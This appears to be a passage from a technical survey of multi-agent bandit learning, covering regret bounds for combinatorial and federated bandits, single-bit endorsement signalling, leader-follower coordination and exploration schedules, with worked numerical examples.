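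Whether structure helps can also depend on the number of rounds, T. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Tajdini, Jain and Jamieson, 2023) studies a learner who picks s items out of I, such as a combination of antibiotics. Building the set one item at a time gives regret of order s·I^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Treating every set as a separate option and using a fully sequential strategy gives regret of order √(number of sets × T). With five items out of twenty, there are 15,504 sets, and ignoring constants and logarithms, building the set one item at a time gives lower regret when T is below about 600,000 and higher regret when T is above that.

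There are few small sets, so they are quick to compare, but each round spent on one loses a constant amount of welfare. Over a long horizon, it is better to test full-sized sets. Tajdini and colleagues combine the two approaches by building part of the set greedily and then treating every way of completing it as a separate option. They proved that, for short horizons, regret of order T^(2/3) against a benchmark based on the greedy choice is unavoidable.

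Regret can grow more slowly when it is measured against a weaker benchmark, 63 per cent of the best set's value. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order s√(I·T·log(I/s)). This improves on the T^(2/3) rate that Pokhriyal and colleagues describe as the best known. For s = 5 items chosen from I = 20 over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the regret is about 26,000 without constants, compared with 136,000 for building the set step by step. The algorithm explores throughout, choosing sets at random and shifting probability towards those that have earned high rewards. The result covers choosing a limited number of items, not dividing them among agents, and it assumes that returns diminish in every round, not only on average.

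### Learning rules instead of joint actions

Sometimes each agent gets new private information in every round, and the best action depends on it. The agents then need to learn rules for responding to that information. Kjellqvist and Gattami (2022), in *Learning Optimal Team-Decisions*, study a case where those rules have a simple form.

In their numerical example, two agents try to cancel a random disturbance x while keeping their own actions small. Agent i sees x plus its own measurement noise and chooses a number uᵢ. The team's cost is (x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂². The disturbance and both noises are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

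An older theorem by Roy Radner shows that in problems of this type the best rule multiplies each agent's measurement by a fixed number kᵢ. The expected cost is then

(1 + k₁ + k₂)² + 3k₁² + 3k₂².

It is smallest when both agents use −1/5, where it equals 0.6. Doing nothing costs 1.

The agents know neither the cost function nor how their measurements relate to the disturbance, but they only have to learn two numbers, k₁ and k₂. A third agent with one measurement and one action would add one more. Although there are infinitely many possible joint actions, each new agent adds to the number of unknowns instead of multiplying it.

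How fast the agents learn depends on what they see after each round. With gradient feedback, each agent sees a noisy but on average correct estimate of how the cost would have changed with a slightly different kᵢ. The agent then moves kᵢ in the direction that lowers the cost, by a step that shrinks like 1/t in round t. Because the expected cost curves upwards in every direction, the upper bound on the excess cost per round also shrinks like 1/t, so the total over T rounds is at most order ln T.

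With bandit feedback, the agents see only the cost itself, so they have to experiment. In every round, each agent randomly raises or lowers its kᵢ by a small amount ε, then multiplies the cost by the sign of its change and divides by ε. This gives the correct slope on average because the other agents' changes are independent and cancel out, so the agents don't need to communicate.

The experiments add a loss of order ε² in each round. But a smaller ε makes the slope estimates noisier, which adds a loss of order 1/(ε²t). The two are equal when ε² is 1/√t. The loss per round then shrinks like 1/√t, and total regret is of order √T. This is the rate derived earlier for exploring first when the loss grows with the square of a small error, although these agents never stop exploring.

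For the two-agent example, Kjellqvist and Gattami calculated regret bounds of 46,000(1 + ln T) with gradient feedback and 1,420,000·√T with bandit feedback. In 1,280 simulations, the agents' regret was far below both bounds. The bounds are so loose that agents who did nothing, losing 0.4 per round, would stay within the gradient-feedback bound for about 1.8 million rounds and the bandit-feedback bound for about 12.6 trillion.

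### Agents who face the same problem

In all of these cases, an extra agent adds something to learn. When every agent has its own copy of the same problem, an extra agent instead makes learning easier, because the agents can pool their samples.

Fourati, Alouini and Aggarwal (2024), in *Federated Combinatorial Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse n agents connected to a central server. The server runs an offline algorithm and announces each action whose value it needs. All the agents play that action and send back their averages, and the server combines them. If an action needs r trials, each agent contributes r/n, so the regret of one agent is at most about

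ηr/n + T · δ · √(ln T/r).

Minimising this gives an r that grows like n^(2/3). Each agent's share, r/n, and its regret bound both fall like n^(−1/3). Eight agents together collect four times as many samples as one agent would, while each explores for half as long and has half the regret bound. Each agent's exploration length falls by less than a factor of eight because using some of the extra samples to improve accuracy gives a lower regret bound.

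When seven agents with three actions each share a game whose payoff depends on their combination of actions, the regret bound over a million rounds is 1,177,000. If each agent instead had its own copy of the same three-option problem and they pooled their samples, the bound would be about 68,000 per agent.

Pooling helps less when the offline algorithm needs many more values to get close to its best guarantee. Fourati and colleagues consider algorithms that reach a fraction α − ε of the best payoff after requesting a number of values proportional to 1/ε^β. With ε chosen to suit the horizon T, their bound on regret per agent for n agents grows like n^(−1/(3+β))·T^((2+β)/(3+β)). When β = 2, having eight agents instead of one reduces the bound by only about a third. *Adversarial Resilience of Poisson-Process Submodular Maximization over Matroids, and Full-Bandit Learning* (2026) applies the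 same approach to a newer offline algorithm that handles more general restrictions on which items can be combined.

Agents can also divide the options among themselves instead of all testing the same one. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) does this while dropping options that are clearly worse. With nine options, ninety agents can collect ten samples of each option per round. They would complete the earlier known-gap plan's 581 trials per option in 59 rounds, while a single agent would need 5,230.

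Pooling results works only if an option has the same mean payoff for every agent. Otherwise the combined average is a biased estimate of any one agent's mean payoff, and adding agents does not remove the bias. Agents must also be willing to share their results. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2025) gives the example of online shoppers who review office supplies but not products they consider private.

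In the model, each agent shares results for only some options, and at least one agent is willing to share results for each option. If everyone shares results for a poor option but only one agent does so for the best, the group tests the poor one far more than necessary, because ruling it out also requires an accurate average for the best option, which comes from a single agent. The proposed method, Balanced-ETC, prevents this oversampling by letting an agent explore only while the options it can report on are not too far ahead in sample count. Otherwise the agent plays whichever remaining option looks best.

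Shao and colleagues proved that the part of total regret that grows with ln T does not depend on the number of agents. Regret per agent therefore approaches a constant as more agents join. In their experiment with ten options and a million rounds, the bound gives a constant of about 10,900, but the measured average regret per agent fell towards zero. They also proved that some sharing is essential, because total regret is proportional to the number of agents if the number of shared results grows more slowly than ln T.

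The gains can be uneven. If only one agent is willing to report on a poor option, that agent has to explore it alone, and in the simulations the worst-off agent sometimes lost more than it would have by learning alone. To fix this, Shao and colleagues add a central platform that pays agents for playing poor options and charges everyone for the results they receive. Over a long enough horizon, every agent then does at least as well as it would alone, but in the simulations the platform covered its costs only with about 4,000 agents or more.

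## Can agents who see only their own payoffs find the best joint action?

In most of the settings so far, the agents could work out the welfare of the joint actions they tried, but often agents cannot do this. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives the example of a wind farm, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others. Each controller can measure its own turbine's power output but has no access to the other turbines' settings, and engineers do not know exactly how the turbines interact. If every controller maximises its own turbine's output, the farm may produce less in total than it could.

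An agent that sees only its own payoffs does not know which joint action the group just played or how well the others did. Kiremitci and colleagues proved that the group can still find the best joint action if each agent broadcasts one bit per round.

### The single-bit algorithm

Before play, the agents agree on an exploration length K and a number ε between 0 and 1. Agent i knows its own weight wᵢ in the welfare sum, scaled so that its weighted payoff wᵢuᵢ is always below 1. The agent may also have a threshold λᵢ that its payoff must exceed. Each exploration round has three steps.

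1. Every agent picks one of its actions uniformly at random and observes its own payoff uᵢ.
2. Every agent broadcasts 1 for "content" or 0 for "discontent". It sends 0 if its payoff is λᵢ or less. Otherwise it sends 1 with probability ε^(1 − wᵢuᵢ), and 0 the rest of the time.
3. If all the bits are 1, every agent adds one to its count for the action it has just played.

After round K, each agent commits to the action with its highest count. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 1, an agent is content 10 per cent of the time with a payoff of 0.5 and 63 per cent of the time with a payoff of 0.9.

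The exponential form matters because the agents draw their bits independently. The probabilities multiply, so the exponents add:

P(all content, given a) = ε^(1 − w₁u₁(a)) × … × ε^(1 − wₙuₙ(a)) = ε^(n − W(a)).

How often the group endorses a joint action therefore depends only on that action's welfare, although no agent learns what that welfare is. If ε is 10⁻⁵, an increase of 0.2 in welfare makes unanimous endorsement ten times as likely. The group never endorses a joint action that leaves any agent at or below its threshold. The other joint actions are called feasible, and M is the number of feasible joint actions.

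### Why separate counts point to the best joint action

Each agent counts endorsements of its own actions, not of joint actions. Its count for one action therefore combines the endorsements of every joint action that included it while the others played at random. The same kind of pooling made separate averages misleading in the running example. Kiremitci and colleagues avoid this problem by making ε so small that the group endorses the best joint action more often than all other joint actions combined.

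Under random play, each of the N joint actions comes up with probability 1/N. The probability that the agents play a and all endorse it in a given round is therefore

θ(a) = ε^(n − W(a))/N.

Let a* be the best feasible joint action, Δ its welfare gap to the second best, and θ₂ the value of θ for the second best. Suppose that, for some δ > 0,

ε ≤ (M + δ)^(−1/Δ).

Then θ(a*) = ε^(−Δ) · θ₂, which is at least (M + δ)θ₂. The other M − 1 feasible joint actions have at most θ₂ each, so their total is at most (M − 1)θ₂.

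The agents observe frequencies instead of probabilities, so the proof needs room for error. Set ξ = δθ₂/M, and suppose that the observed frequency of every endorsed joint action is within ξ of θ(a). The frequency for a* is then at least

(M + δ)θ₂ − ξ = Mθ₂ + (M − 1)ξ,

while the frequencies of all its rivals add up to at most (M − 1)θ₂ + (M − 1)ξ. The best joint action still leads by at least θ₂.

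Every endorsement of a* counts toward each agent's own part of a*, and some endorsements of other joint actions may count toward it too. Only endorsements of other joint actions can count toward an agent's remaining actions, and even all of these together are fewer than the endorsements of a*. Each agent therefore picks its part of a*, so together they play a*.

In the three-by-three example, suppose both agents observe the payoffs in the table exactly and have a weight of 1. Welfare is twice the shared payoff u, and its two highest values are 1.6 and 1.4, so Δ is 0.2. If all nine joint actions are feasible and δ = 1, the condition becomes ε ≤ 10⁻⁵. At ε = 10⁻⁵, each agent can expect the following.

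| Own action | Average payoff during random play | Endorsements per million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1,111 |

The average payoffs favour action 1, but the endorsement counts correctly favour action 3. Action 1 has the better average because it often earns a mediocre 0.5 where action 3 earns 0.3. Mediocre payoffs hardly affect the counts, since a joint action with a payoff of 0.5 adds about one endorsement per million rounds.

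### How long must the agents explore?

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one frequency is off by ξ or more by 2e^(−2Kξ²), and a union bound multiplies this by M. If no frequency is that far off, the agents commit to a* and lose nothing more. With Δ_max as the largest welfare loss in one round, regret is at most

KΔ_max + 2M · e^(−2Kξ²) · TΔ_max.

This has the same form as the bound for a known gap, and setting its derivative to zero gives

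K* = ln(4MTξ²)/(2ξ²).

The chance of a wrong commitment is then at most 1/(2Tξ²), and the regret bound is Δ_max · (ln(4MTξ²) + 1)/(2ξ²). It grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but its constant can be enormous. For the running example with T = 10¹²:

1. θ₂ = (10⁻⁵)^0.6/9 ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, so ξ = θ₂/9 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.
2. 4MTξ² ≈ 5,490, and its logarithm is about 8.61.
3. K* ≈ 8.61/(3.05 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁰.

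Under the formula, the agents play randomly for 28 billion rounds before choosing among nine joint actions. For horizons below about 18 billion rounds, the bound exceeds the most the agents could lose.

Nearly all of this exploration is unnecessary. The following calculation, which is new here and does not come from Kiremitci and colleagues, uses a tail bound suited to rare events. Let p be the probability that a round ends with an endorsement of the best joint action, and q the probability that it ends with an endorsement of any other. The agents can go wrong only if the rivals' total count catches up with the count for the best. Let D be the rivals' total minus the best's count, and let z = √(p/q), which is above 1. By Markov's inequality, P(D ≥ 0) is at most the expected value of z^D. Each round multiplies that expected value by

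1 − p − q + p/z + qz = 1 − (√p − √q)²,

so the chance of a wrong commitment is at most exp(−K(√p − √q)²).

In the example, p ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻³ and q ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a rate of 5.12 × 10⁻⁴ per round. The largest welfare loss is 1, so the best exploration length under this bound is ln(5.12 × 10⁸)/(5.12 × 10⁻⁴), or about 39,000 rounds instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁰. The regret bound falls to about 41,000. The longer exploration would collect 31 million endorsements of (3,3), but in 39,000 rounds the agents can expect about 43 endorsements of (3,3) and four or five of everything else, which is already a clear result.

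Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for a variance of 1/4, while an event that happens once in 900 rounds has a variance of about 1/900. This accounts for a factor of about 225. Most of the rest arises because the proof requires every frequency to be within ξ, which is one ninetieth of p, although the agents only have to tell apart two totals that differ by a factor of almost ten.

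The condition on ε is also stricter than this table requires, because action 3 has the highest expected count for any ε below about 0.37. With ε = 0.01, endorsements are much more common, and the same kind of tail bound gives an exploration length of about 12,000 rounds. But the agents would need to know the table to choose that value safely. The stricter condition is safe in every game with nine feasible joint actions and the same gap.

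### What the guarantee assumes

The agents must choose ε based on the welfare gap, which they do not know. If the payoff at (1,1) were 0.78 instead of 0.7, the gap would be 0.04 and the condition would require ε ≤ 10⁻²⁵. The agents would then endorse (3,3) about once in 90 billion rounds. A low guess at the gap is safe but can make exploration impractically long.

The best joint action must also be unique. Suppose that (1,2), (1,3), (2,1) and (3,1) all pay 0.8 and every other joint action pays nothing. For each agent, action 1 receives half of the endorsements, and actions 2 and 3 receive a quarter each. Both agents therefore commit to action 1 and earn nothing, because (1,1) pays nothing. Longer exploration makes this outcome more certain. Kiremitci and colleagues note that both assumptions become unnecessary if the agents can see the joint action. The agents can then count endorsements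 of joint actions, and the expected counts rank the joint actions by welfare for any ε below 1.

The proof also assumes that payoffs are exact, and this assumption matters. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1, with the means in the table (and weights just below 1, to satisfy the scaling condition). When ε is tiny, an agent is content almost only after a payoff of 1, so its chance of being content is proportional to the mean payoff instead of growing exponentially with it. If both agents receive the same random payoff, their counts are proportional to the separate averages, and they choose (1,1) again. If they receive independent payoffs, the chance that both endorse a joint action is proportional to the square of its mean payoff. The counts for actions 1, 2 and 3 are then in the ratio 83 : 59 : 82, so action 1 still has the highest count, by a narrow margin. To avoid this, the agents could hold each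 joint action for a block of rounds and average their payoffs before sending a bit.

Agents who can follow a timetable can use the same bits to learn much faster. With exact payoffs, they could play each of the nine joint actions for ten rounds while each agent broadcasts the first ten binary digits of its weighted payoff. After 90 rounds, everyone would know the welfare of every joint action to within 0.002. The single-bit algorithm explores for far longer, but an agent running it needs no list of the others' actions and stores only one count for each of its own. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the method to games in which actions also affect future states.

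### Learning without any messages

The exponential rule comes from earlier work by Marden and colleagues, in which agents do not communicate. Each agent remembers a benchmark action, the payoff that came with it, and a mood, either content or discontent.

- A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another, where c is larger than the number of agents.
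- If a content agent's action or payoff differs from the benchmark, it adopts the new pair as its benchmark with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff. Otherwise it becomes discontent.
- A discontent agent plays at random. After each round it becomes content with what it has just played with probability ε^(1 − u).

When all agents are discontent, they simultaneously settle on joint action a with probability proportional to ε^(n − W(a)), as in the single-bit algorithm. They then stay there until one of them experiments. Marden and colleagues proved that the long-run share of time the agents spend at welfare-maximising joint actions approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. They gave no bound on how long this takes.

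Finding the best joint action can take a very long time, because a small ε favours that action but also makes experiments rare. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, each agent experiments less than once in 10¹⁰ rounds on average. A group that settles on a poor joint action may therefore keep playing it for about a billion rounds before anyone tries something else.

Kiremitci and colleagues compared the two methods in a game with ten agents, two actions each and randomly drawn payoffs. They ran the earlier rule for 10¹⁰ rounds with values of ε from 10⁻⁵ to 0.5. Even with the best value of ε, the agents almost never played the best joint action, and average welfare was about 11 per cent below the maximum. This result, from a single game, is consistent with the theorem, which describes a limit, but it shows how little the theorem guarantees over a long finite horizon.

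In the same game, the single-bit algorithm could find the best joint action, but larger values of ε led the agents to commit to worse joint actions, and smaller values required longer exploration. Kiremitci and colleagues also sampled 20,000 random games to see how small ε had to be, and found that larger welfare gaps allowed larger values. Their regret bound is of little use for a game this size. If the best welfare is 8.5, the runner-up's is 8 and all 1,024 joint actions are feasible, the bound with δ = 1 is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10³⁶ rounds. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the bound that the method is practical for ten agents.

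The messages also remove the need for interdependence, the condition that every group of agents can affect the payoff of someone outside it. Marden and colleagues give an example of how the rule without messages can fail when this condition doesn't hold. Agent 1 earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 earns 3/4 if both play B, 1/4 if both play A, and nothing otherwise. Welfare is highest when both play B, but agent 1's payoffs don't reveal its effect on agent 2, and the agents can settle on A in the long run. With broadcast bits, agent 1 would learn that agent 2 was discontent.

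One faulty agent can destroy a game's interdependence. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a game in which two agents earn 0.5 each if both play A and 0.2 each if both play B. If they play differently, the one playing B earns 0.8 and the other earns nothing. If agent 1 is stuck on A, its part of the best joint action, it no longer responds to agent 2. Agent 2 then learns to play B for its own benefit, and welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.8. In any interdependent game, if one agent instead plays at random forever, the other agents stay discontent and play never settles.

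Shah and Marden proved that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can avoid such failures in every interdependent game. They construct two three-agent games with different best joint actions. Once the third agent is stuck on one action, the first agent receives exactly the same payoffs in both games, so it cannot tell which of its actions is part of the best joint action. They also proved that for every welfare-maximising rule of this kind, there is a game in which some agent gains by switching to a different rule.

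These theorems do not cover the single-bit algorithm, because its agents communicate, but that algorithm is also vulnerable. An agent that always broadcasts 0 prevents every endorsement, and one that always broadcasts 1 removes its own payoff from the total that the group maximises.

### Common goals, different observations

The problem is easier if each joint action has the same mean payoff for every agent, because an agent can then estimate welfare from its own payoffs. Chang and colleagues study what happens when the agents still differ in what they observe. If the agents always receive the same payoff and follow the shared timetable described earlier, each can predict what the others will do next, even when actions are hidden. They can therefore act as one decision-maker and use upper confidence bounds, with regret of order ln T.

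If the agents instead receive independent payoffs with the same mean, the same rule may never find the best joint action, even when they see one another's actions. Chang and colleagues construct a game with two agents and two actions each. After every joint action has been tried once, (2,1) may look best to agent 1 and (1,2) to agent 2. Each agent then plays action 2, which produces (2,2), a joint action 0.6 worse than the best. The other three joint actions have each had one trial, so their confidence margins remain equal and their order never changes. Further payoffs from (2,2) cannot change either agent's choice of action, so the agents play (2,2) for ever. Such a start has a positive probability, so expected regret grows in proportion to T. Hiding the actions would only give the agents less information.

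A timetable prevents this trap because it tells the agents to keep trying every joint action, whatever their own payoffs suggest. In the running example, suppose that each agent sees only its own independent payoffs, and that both know the gaps and the horizon of a million rounds. A disagreement loses 0.5 per round, and either agent may be the one who is wrong, so after m trials of each joint action the regret bound becomes

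3m + 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 2e^(−m/100).

The minimum is at m ≈ 811, compared with 581 when the agents share a payoff, and its value rises from about 2,040 to 2,730. Private payoffs increase the best exploration length by 40 per cent here, because the chance of disagreement falls exponentially with m.

In Chang and colleagues' version, the agents don't need to know the gaps or the horizon. They try every joint action a few times, commit until the round number reaches the next power of two, and then explore again, with more trials each time. If the number of trials per phase is g, regret is of order g · ln T, and g can grow arbitrarily slowly. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, this method had lower regret than an older algorithm that uses the gap and explores heavily at first, although the older algorithm's regret has a better growth rate.

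The agents can let g grow as slowly as they like, but the proof applies only once g is large enough. For a gap of 0.1, g must have averaged about 1,200 trials per phase, which would take thousands of phases if the agents start with one trial and add one in each phase. Two equally good joint actions also cause a problem, because the agents may commit to different ones.

Agents who can see one another's actions have a better option. In *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023), the agents go through the joint actions in an agreed order, and each keeps its own confidence intervals. When an agent's data rule out the next joint action, it deliberately plays something else. The others see the deviation and drop that joint action too, so all the agents have the same list of candidates. In the running example, the agents would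 need at most eight such signals. Regret is of order ln T, and ties do no harm because the agents keep playing the remaining joint actions in the same order.

Agents must observe the signal accurately, since one misread action could eliminate the best joint action. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-$K$ Arm Identification* suggests repeating each signal over several rounds. It also compares how many extra trials agents need to identify the best joint actions with a given confidence when different kinds of information are missing. If payoffs are private but actions are visible, this adds only a term logarithmic in the number of agents. If actions are hidden too, the agents return to a fixed timetable and use margins twice as wide, which takes four times as many trials.

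Agreement can be easier when the agents have to agree on only one number. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (Parada, Zhao and Chang, 2026) studies actions that vary continuously. Each agent estimates how steeply payoffs can change to decide how finely to divide the range of actions, and all agents must arrive at the same division. They do so automatically if they receive common payoffs or can see each other's actions. Otherwise, they round their estimates with a random shift, which does not increase the leading term of their regret.

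### Leaders and followers

Agents can also coordinate without an agreed order if one adapts to the other. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) considers two agents who see each other's actions but may miss payoffs. An agent that misses a payoff of 1 unknowingly records it as 0. This lowers all of its averages in the same proportion, which preserves the ranking of joint actions but narrows the gaps between them.

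The agent who misses fewer payoffs is the leader. It computes an upper confidence bound for each joint action and plays its part of the one with the highest bound, as though its partner will play the other part. The follower predicts the leader's next action by drawing at random from the leader's last few actions. It then considers only the joint actions that contain the predicted action, and plays its part of the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Only one agent makes predictions, because two agents who tried to follow each other could keep switching actions without ever settling on a joint action.

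Bıyık and colleagues proved that regret is of order ln T if the leader plays each choice twice in a row and the follower predicts that the leader will repeat its last action. The prediction is right in at least half of the rounds. This gives the team enough trials of the joint actions the leader wants to test, and once the leader settles on an action, the follower has only its own action left to learn.

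The experiments used a table of mean payoffs with 0.8 and 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 and 0.2 elsewhere, where agents can easily get stuck at 0.6. The leader saw every payoff, and the follower missed half of the successes. For these values, the theorem's bound is about 540 ln T, or 7,500 over a million rounds. In the simulations, regret grew in proportion to the horizon when two agents each ran a standard single-agent method on the joint actions. It grew more slowly with a leader and a follower, even when the leader did not repeat its choices. The method also worked for three and four agents in a hierarchy where each agent predicts those above it.

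A follower needs no agreement with its partner before play, so the partner can be a person. Bıyık and colleagues had 58 participants stack burgers with a robot, most of them through an online interface. Each participant chose one layer while the robot chose the next, and the robot could detect only half of the satisfied customers. Each participant made 20 burgers with a partner-aware robot and 20 with one that used ordinary upper confidence bounds. With the partner-aware robot, regret averaged 2.7 and 13.5 of the 20 customers were satisfied on average, compared with 3.6 and 12.7 with the ordinary robot. Participants also said that the ordinary robot insisted more often on poor burgers. Each robot had already practised on 20 burgers with a simulated partner, so the experiment tested cooperation in the later stages of learning. It had too few rounds to show how regret grows.

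## How should exploration be scheduled when the length of play is unknown or payoffs change?

Most of the plans so far assume that agents know the horizon T. The worst-case exploration length K* grows like T^(2/3), so agents cannot compute it without knowing T. In the three-by-three example, agents who plan for a million rounds explore for 62,900 of them. If play stops after 50,000 rounds, they will have spent every round exploring. If it continues for 100 million, their regret bound is 14.6 million, over three times the bound for agents who planned for that horizon.

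### Restarting with longer horizons

When the length of play is unknown, a learner can guess a horizon and restart with a longer one whenever play continues past the guess. This is usually called the doubling trick because the guesses typically double. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) works out how much the trick increases the regret bound for any method whose regret over T rounds is at most c·T^γ.

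Suppose the horizon grows by a factor b at each restart. The bound is worst when play stops just after a restart. The run that has just begun was planned for (b − 1)T rounds, and each earlier run was shorter than the next by a factor b. Charging every run in full gives

c·((b − 1)T)^γ · (1 + b^(−γ) + b^(−2γ) + …) = c·T^γ · b^γ(b − 1)^γ/(b^γ − 1).

For γ = 2/3 and b = 2, restarting multiplies the bound by 2.70, which raises it from 188,700 to about 510,000 in the example with a million rounds. The best choice of b, about 1.64, lowers the factor only to 2.64.

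Part of this factor comes from counting the last run's full bound even when that run has barely started. Exploration makes up only a third of a run's bound, so if play stops as soon as the latest exploration phase ends, the true factor is about 2.0. Agents can lower it further by keeping their data, and Slivkins remarks that forgetting everything at each restart is not very practical. If they explore on a fixed schedule, the old averages remain valid, and each restart only requires enough extra exploration to reach the length needed for the new horizon. This lowers the factor to about 1.4, ignoring logarithms.

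Doubling works badly when regret grows only like ln T, as it does when the agents know the gap. Since ln T hardly changes when T doubles, each run adds almost as much regret as the next, which is twice as long. If a run of L rounds has regret c·ln L, the 20 runs in a million rounds have a total regret of about 130c, compared with 14c for a single run. Besson and Kaufmann proved that if a method's regret is at least of order ln T, restarting it at horizons that grow by a constant factor gives regret of at least order (ln T)².

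The horizons therefore have to grow faster. If each is the square of the one before, its logarithm doubles at every restart, and the last run accounts for at least half of the total. With horizons of 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million, the logarithms are 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. The total for agents who stop just after round 10,000 is 34.5c instead of 9.2c. The ratio is never much above 4, because the last horizon can be as long as T², which doubles the logarithm, and the earlier runs together add no more than the last one, which at most doubles the total again.

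Squaring the horizon would work very badly for agents who do not know the gap. Just after round 10,000, they would begin a run planned for 100 million rounds and explore for the next 1.5 million. Besson and Kaufmann suspect that some fast-growing schedule may preserve both logarithmic bounds and bounds that grow like a power of T. This seems impossible with fixed-length exploration, because if the horizon jumps from T to T^b, the next exploration phase lasts about T^(2b/3) rounds, which is too long to preserve the power bound for any b above 1.

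Besson and Kaufmann also simulated fully sequential strategies that need to know the horizon, using nine options and 45,678 rounds. Doubling the guessed horizon caused too many restarts, and regret was high. Squaring it, starting from a guess of 200, did about as well as knowing the true horizon until round 40,000, when the second guess ran out. The test was favourable to squaring, which had restarted only once before that round.

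### Exploring less and less often

Agents can avoid restarts by spreading exploration over the whole of play, a method called epsilon-greedy. In round t, they choose a joint action at random with probability ε = t^(−1/3)·(N ln t)^(1/3), capped at 1. Otherwise, they play the joint action with the best average payoff so far.

The exponent −1/3 keeps the two parts of regret in balance in every round. The sum of s^(−1/3) over the first t rounds is about 1.5·t^(2/3), so by round t the agents have explored roughly as much as if they had planned for a horizon of t. Slivkins states that regret through round t is at most of order t^(2/3)·(N ln t)^(1/3) for every t, the same rate as for explore-first with a known horizon.

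In the three-by-three example, the agents explore in each of the first 30 rounds, in about 40 per cent of rounds around round 1,000, and in 5 per cent around round 1,000,000. Over a million rounds they explore about 72,000 times, close to the 62,900 under the fixed plan.

The agents in a group have to explore in the same rounds. If agent 1 explores alone while agent 2 keeps playing action 3, they can test only the three joint actions in which agent 2 plays action 3. To coordinate, the agents can agree on a random sequence before play or signal to one another when to explore.

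### Equilibria in games with changing states

Kiremitci and colleagues (2026) study stochastic games and analyse both a fixed exploration phase and exploration that becomes less frequent over time. In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on a state that everyone can see, and the agents' actions influence which state comes next. An agent therefore chooses a strategy, which assigns an action to each state. The value of a joint strategy to an agent is the agent's expected total payoff, with later payoffs discounted.

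The agents look for the joint strategy with the highest welfare among the approximate equilibria, where no agent could gain more than a set tolerance by switching alone. If the tolerances are large enough, every joint strategy qualifies and the agents maximise welfare.

A single round reveals little about a strategy, since it shows one state and one action. The agents therefore explore in phases of L rounds.

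1. Each agent draws a strategy at random and keeps to it for the whole phase, except that in each round it plays a random action with probability ε.
2. From the states and its own payoffs, each agent estimates the value of its strategy and the value of its best response to the others.
3. The agents broadcast bits and count endorsements as in the single-bit algorithm, except that an agent always sends 0 if its best response beats its strategy by more than its tolerance.

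The random actions in step 1 let an agent learn what it could gain by switching, because a fixed strategy never tries a second action in the same state. (Here ε is the probability of a random action, not the parameter of the signal.) Keeping strategies fixed also makes the others' behaviour stable, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, had already separated the two timescales in this way. Their agents evaluate strategies within phases and change them only between phases. They send no messages, because their interests are aligned closely enough that each agent can tell from its own costs whether the team is doing well. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that play converges to a team-optimal joint strategy, but this long-run result does not bound regret.

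In the explore-then-commit version, Kiremitci and colleagues' agents explore for κ phases, so the exploration length is K = κL, and then commit to their most endorsed strategies. With S joint strategies, the chance of a wrong commitment is at most 8S·exp(−2κζ²). The number ζ measures how much error in the endorsement frequencies the agents can tolerate. Choosing κ = ln(8ST)/(2ζ²) reduces this chance to 1/T. If D is the largest welfare loss per round, regret is at most

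D(1 + κL) + CεT,

where C is a constant discussed below. Since κ is of order ln T, so is everything except the last term.

The online version does not require a known horizon. At the start of phase k, each agent signals exploration with probability c/(nk), and all agents explore if at least one signals. The number of exploration phases then grows logarithmically with the total number of phases. If c is large enough, the expected losses from wrong choices add up to a constant.

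| | Explore, then commit | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **When the agents explore** | In the first κ phases | In phase k, with probability at most c/k |
| **What they must know** | T and ζ | ζ |
| **Coefficient of ln T in the bound** | DL/(2ζ²) | DLc, with c above about n/(2ζ²) |
| **Term proportional to T** | CεT | CεT |

The logarithmic term in the online bound is thus at least n times as large. Much of that factor seems to come from the proof, which uses only one agent's announcements to show that exploration is sufficient but includes all n agents' announcements in the total loss from exploring. In late phases, when announcements are rare, the group explores with probability close to c/k, so a c of about 1/(2ζ²) should be enough.

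Both versions still require the agents to know something about the game. The margin ζ depends on the number of equilibria, the welfare of the second-best one and the accuracy of the value estimates. If c is half the required value, the bound on losses from wrong choices grows like √T. Garivier and colleagues found the same √T growth with two actions when the exploration length is halved.

The term CεT arises because the agents evaluate each strategy while the others are deviating at random. They therefore find the best equilibrium of a slightly different game, and longer exploration does not correct this bias. The rest of the regret is logarithmic, so this term eventually dominates for any fixed ε. Reducing ε shrinks the term, but the agents then need longer phases to learn about their alternatives. If the necessary L grew like 1/ε, the best ε would be of order √(ln T/T), and the bound would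 grow like √(T ln T).

Kiremitci and colleagues tested the method on games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent, which have 19,683 joint strategies. In the equilibrium experiments they set ε to 0.15. If welfare is the sum of the agents' values, their discount factor of 0.8 makes C 300 times the largest payoff, so the bound allows a loss of 45 times that payoff in each round. Welfare cannot exceed 15 times that payoff, so the bound is uninformative here. When the aim was only to maximise welfare, they set ε to zero because the agents did not need to know their best responses.

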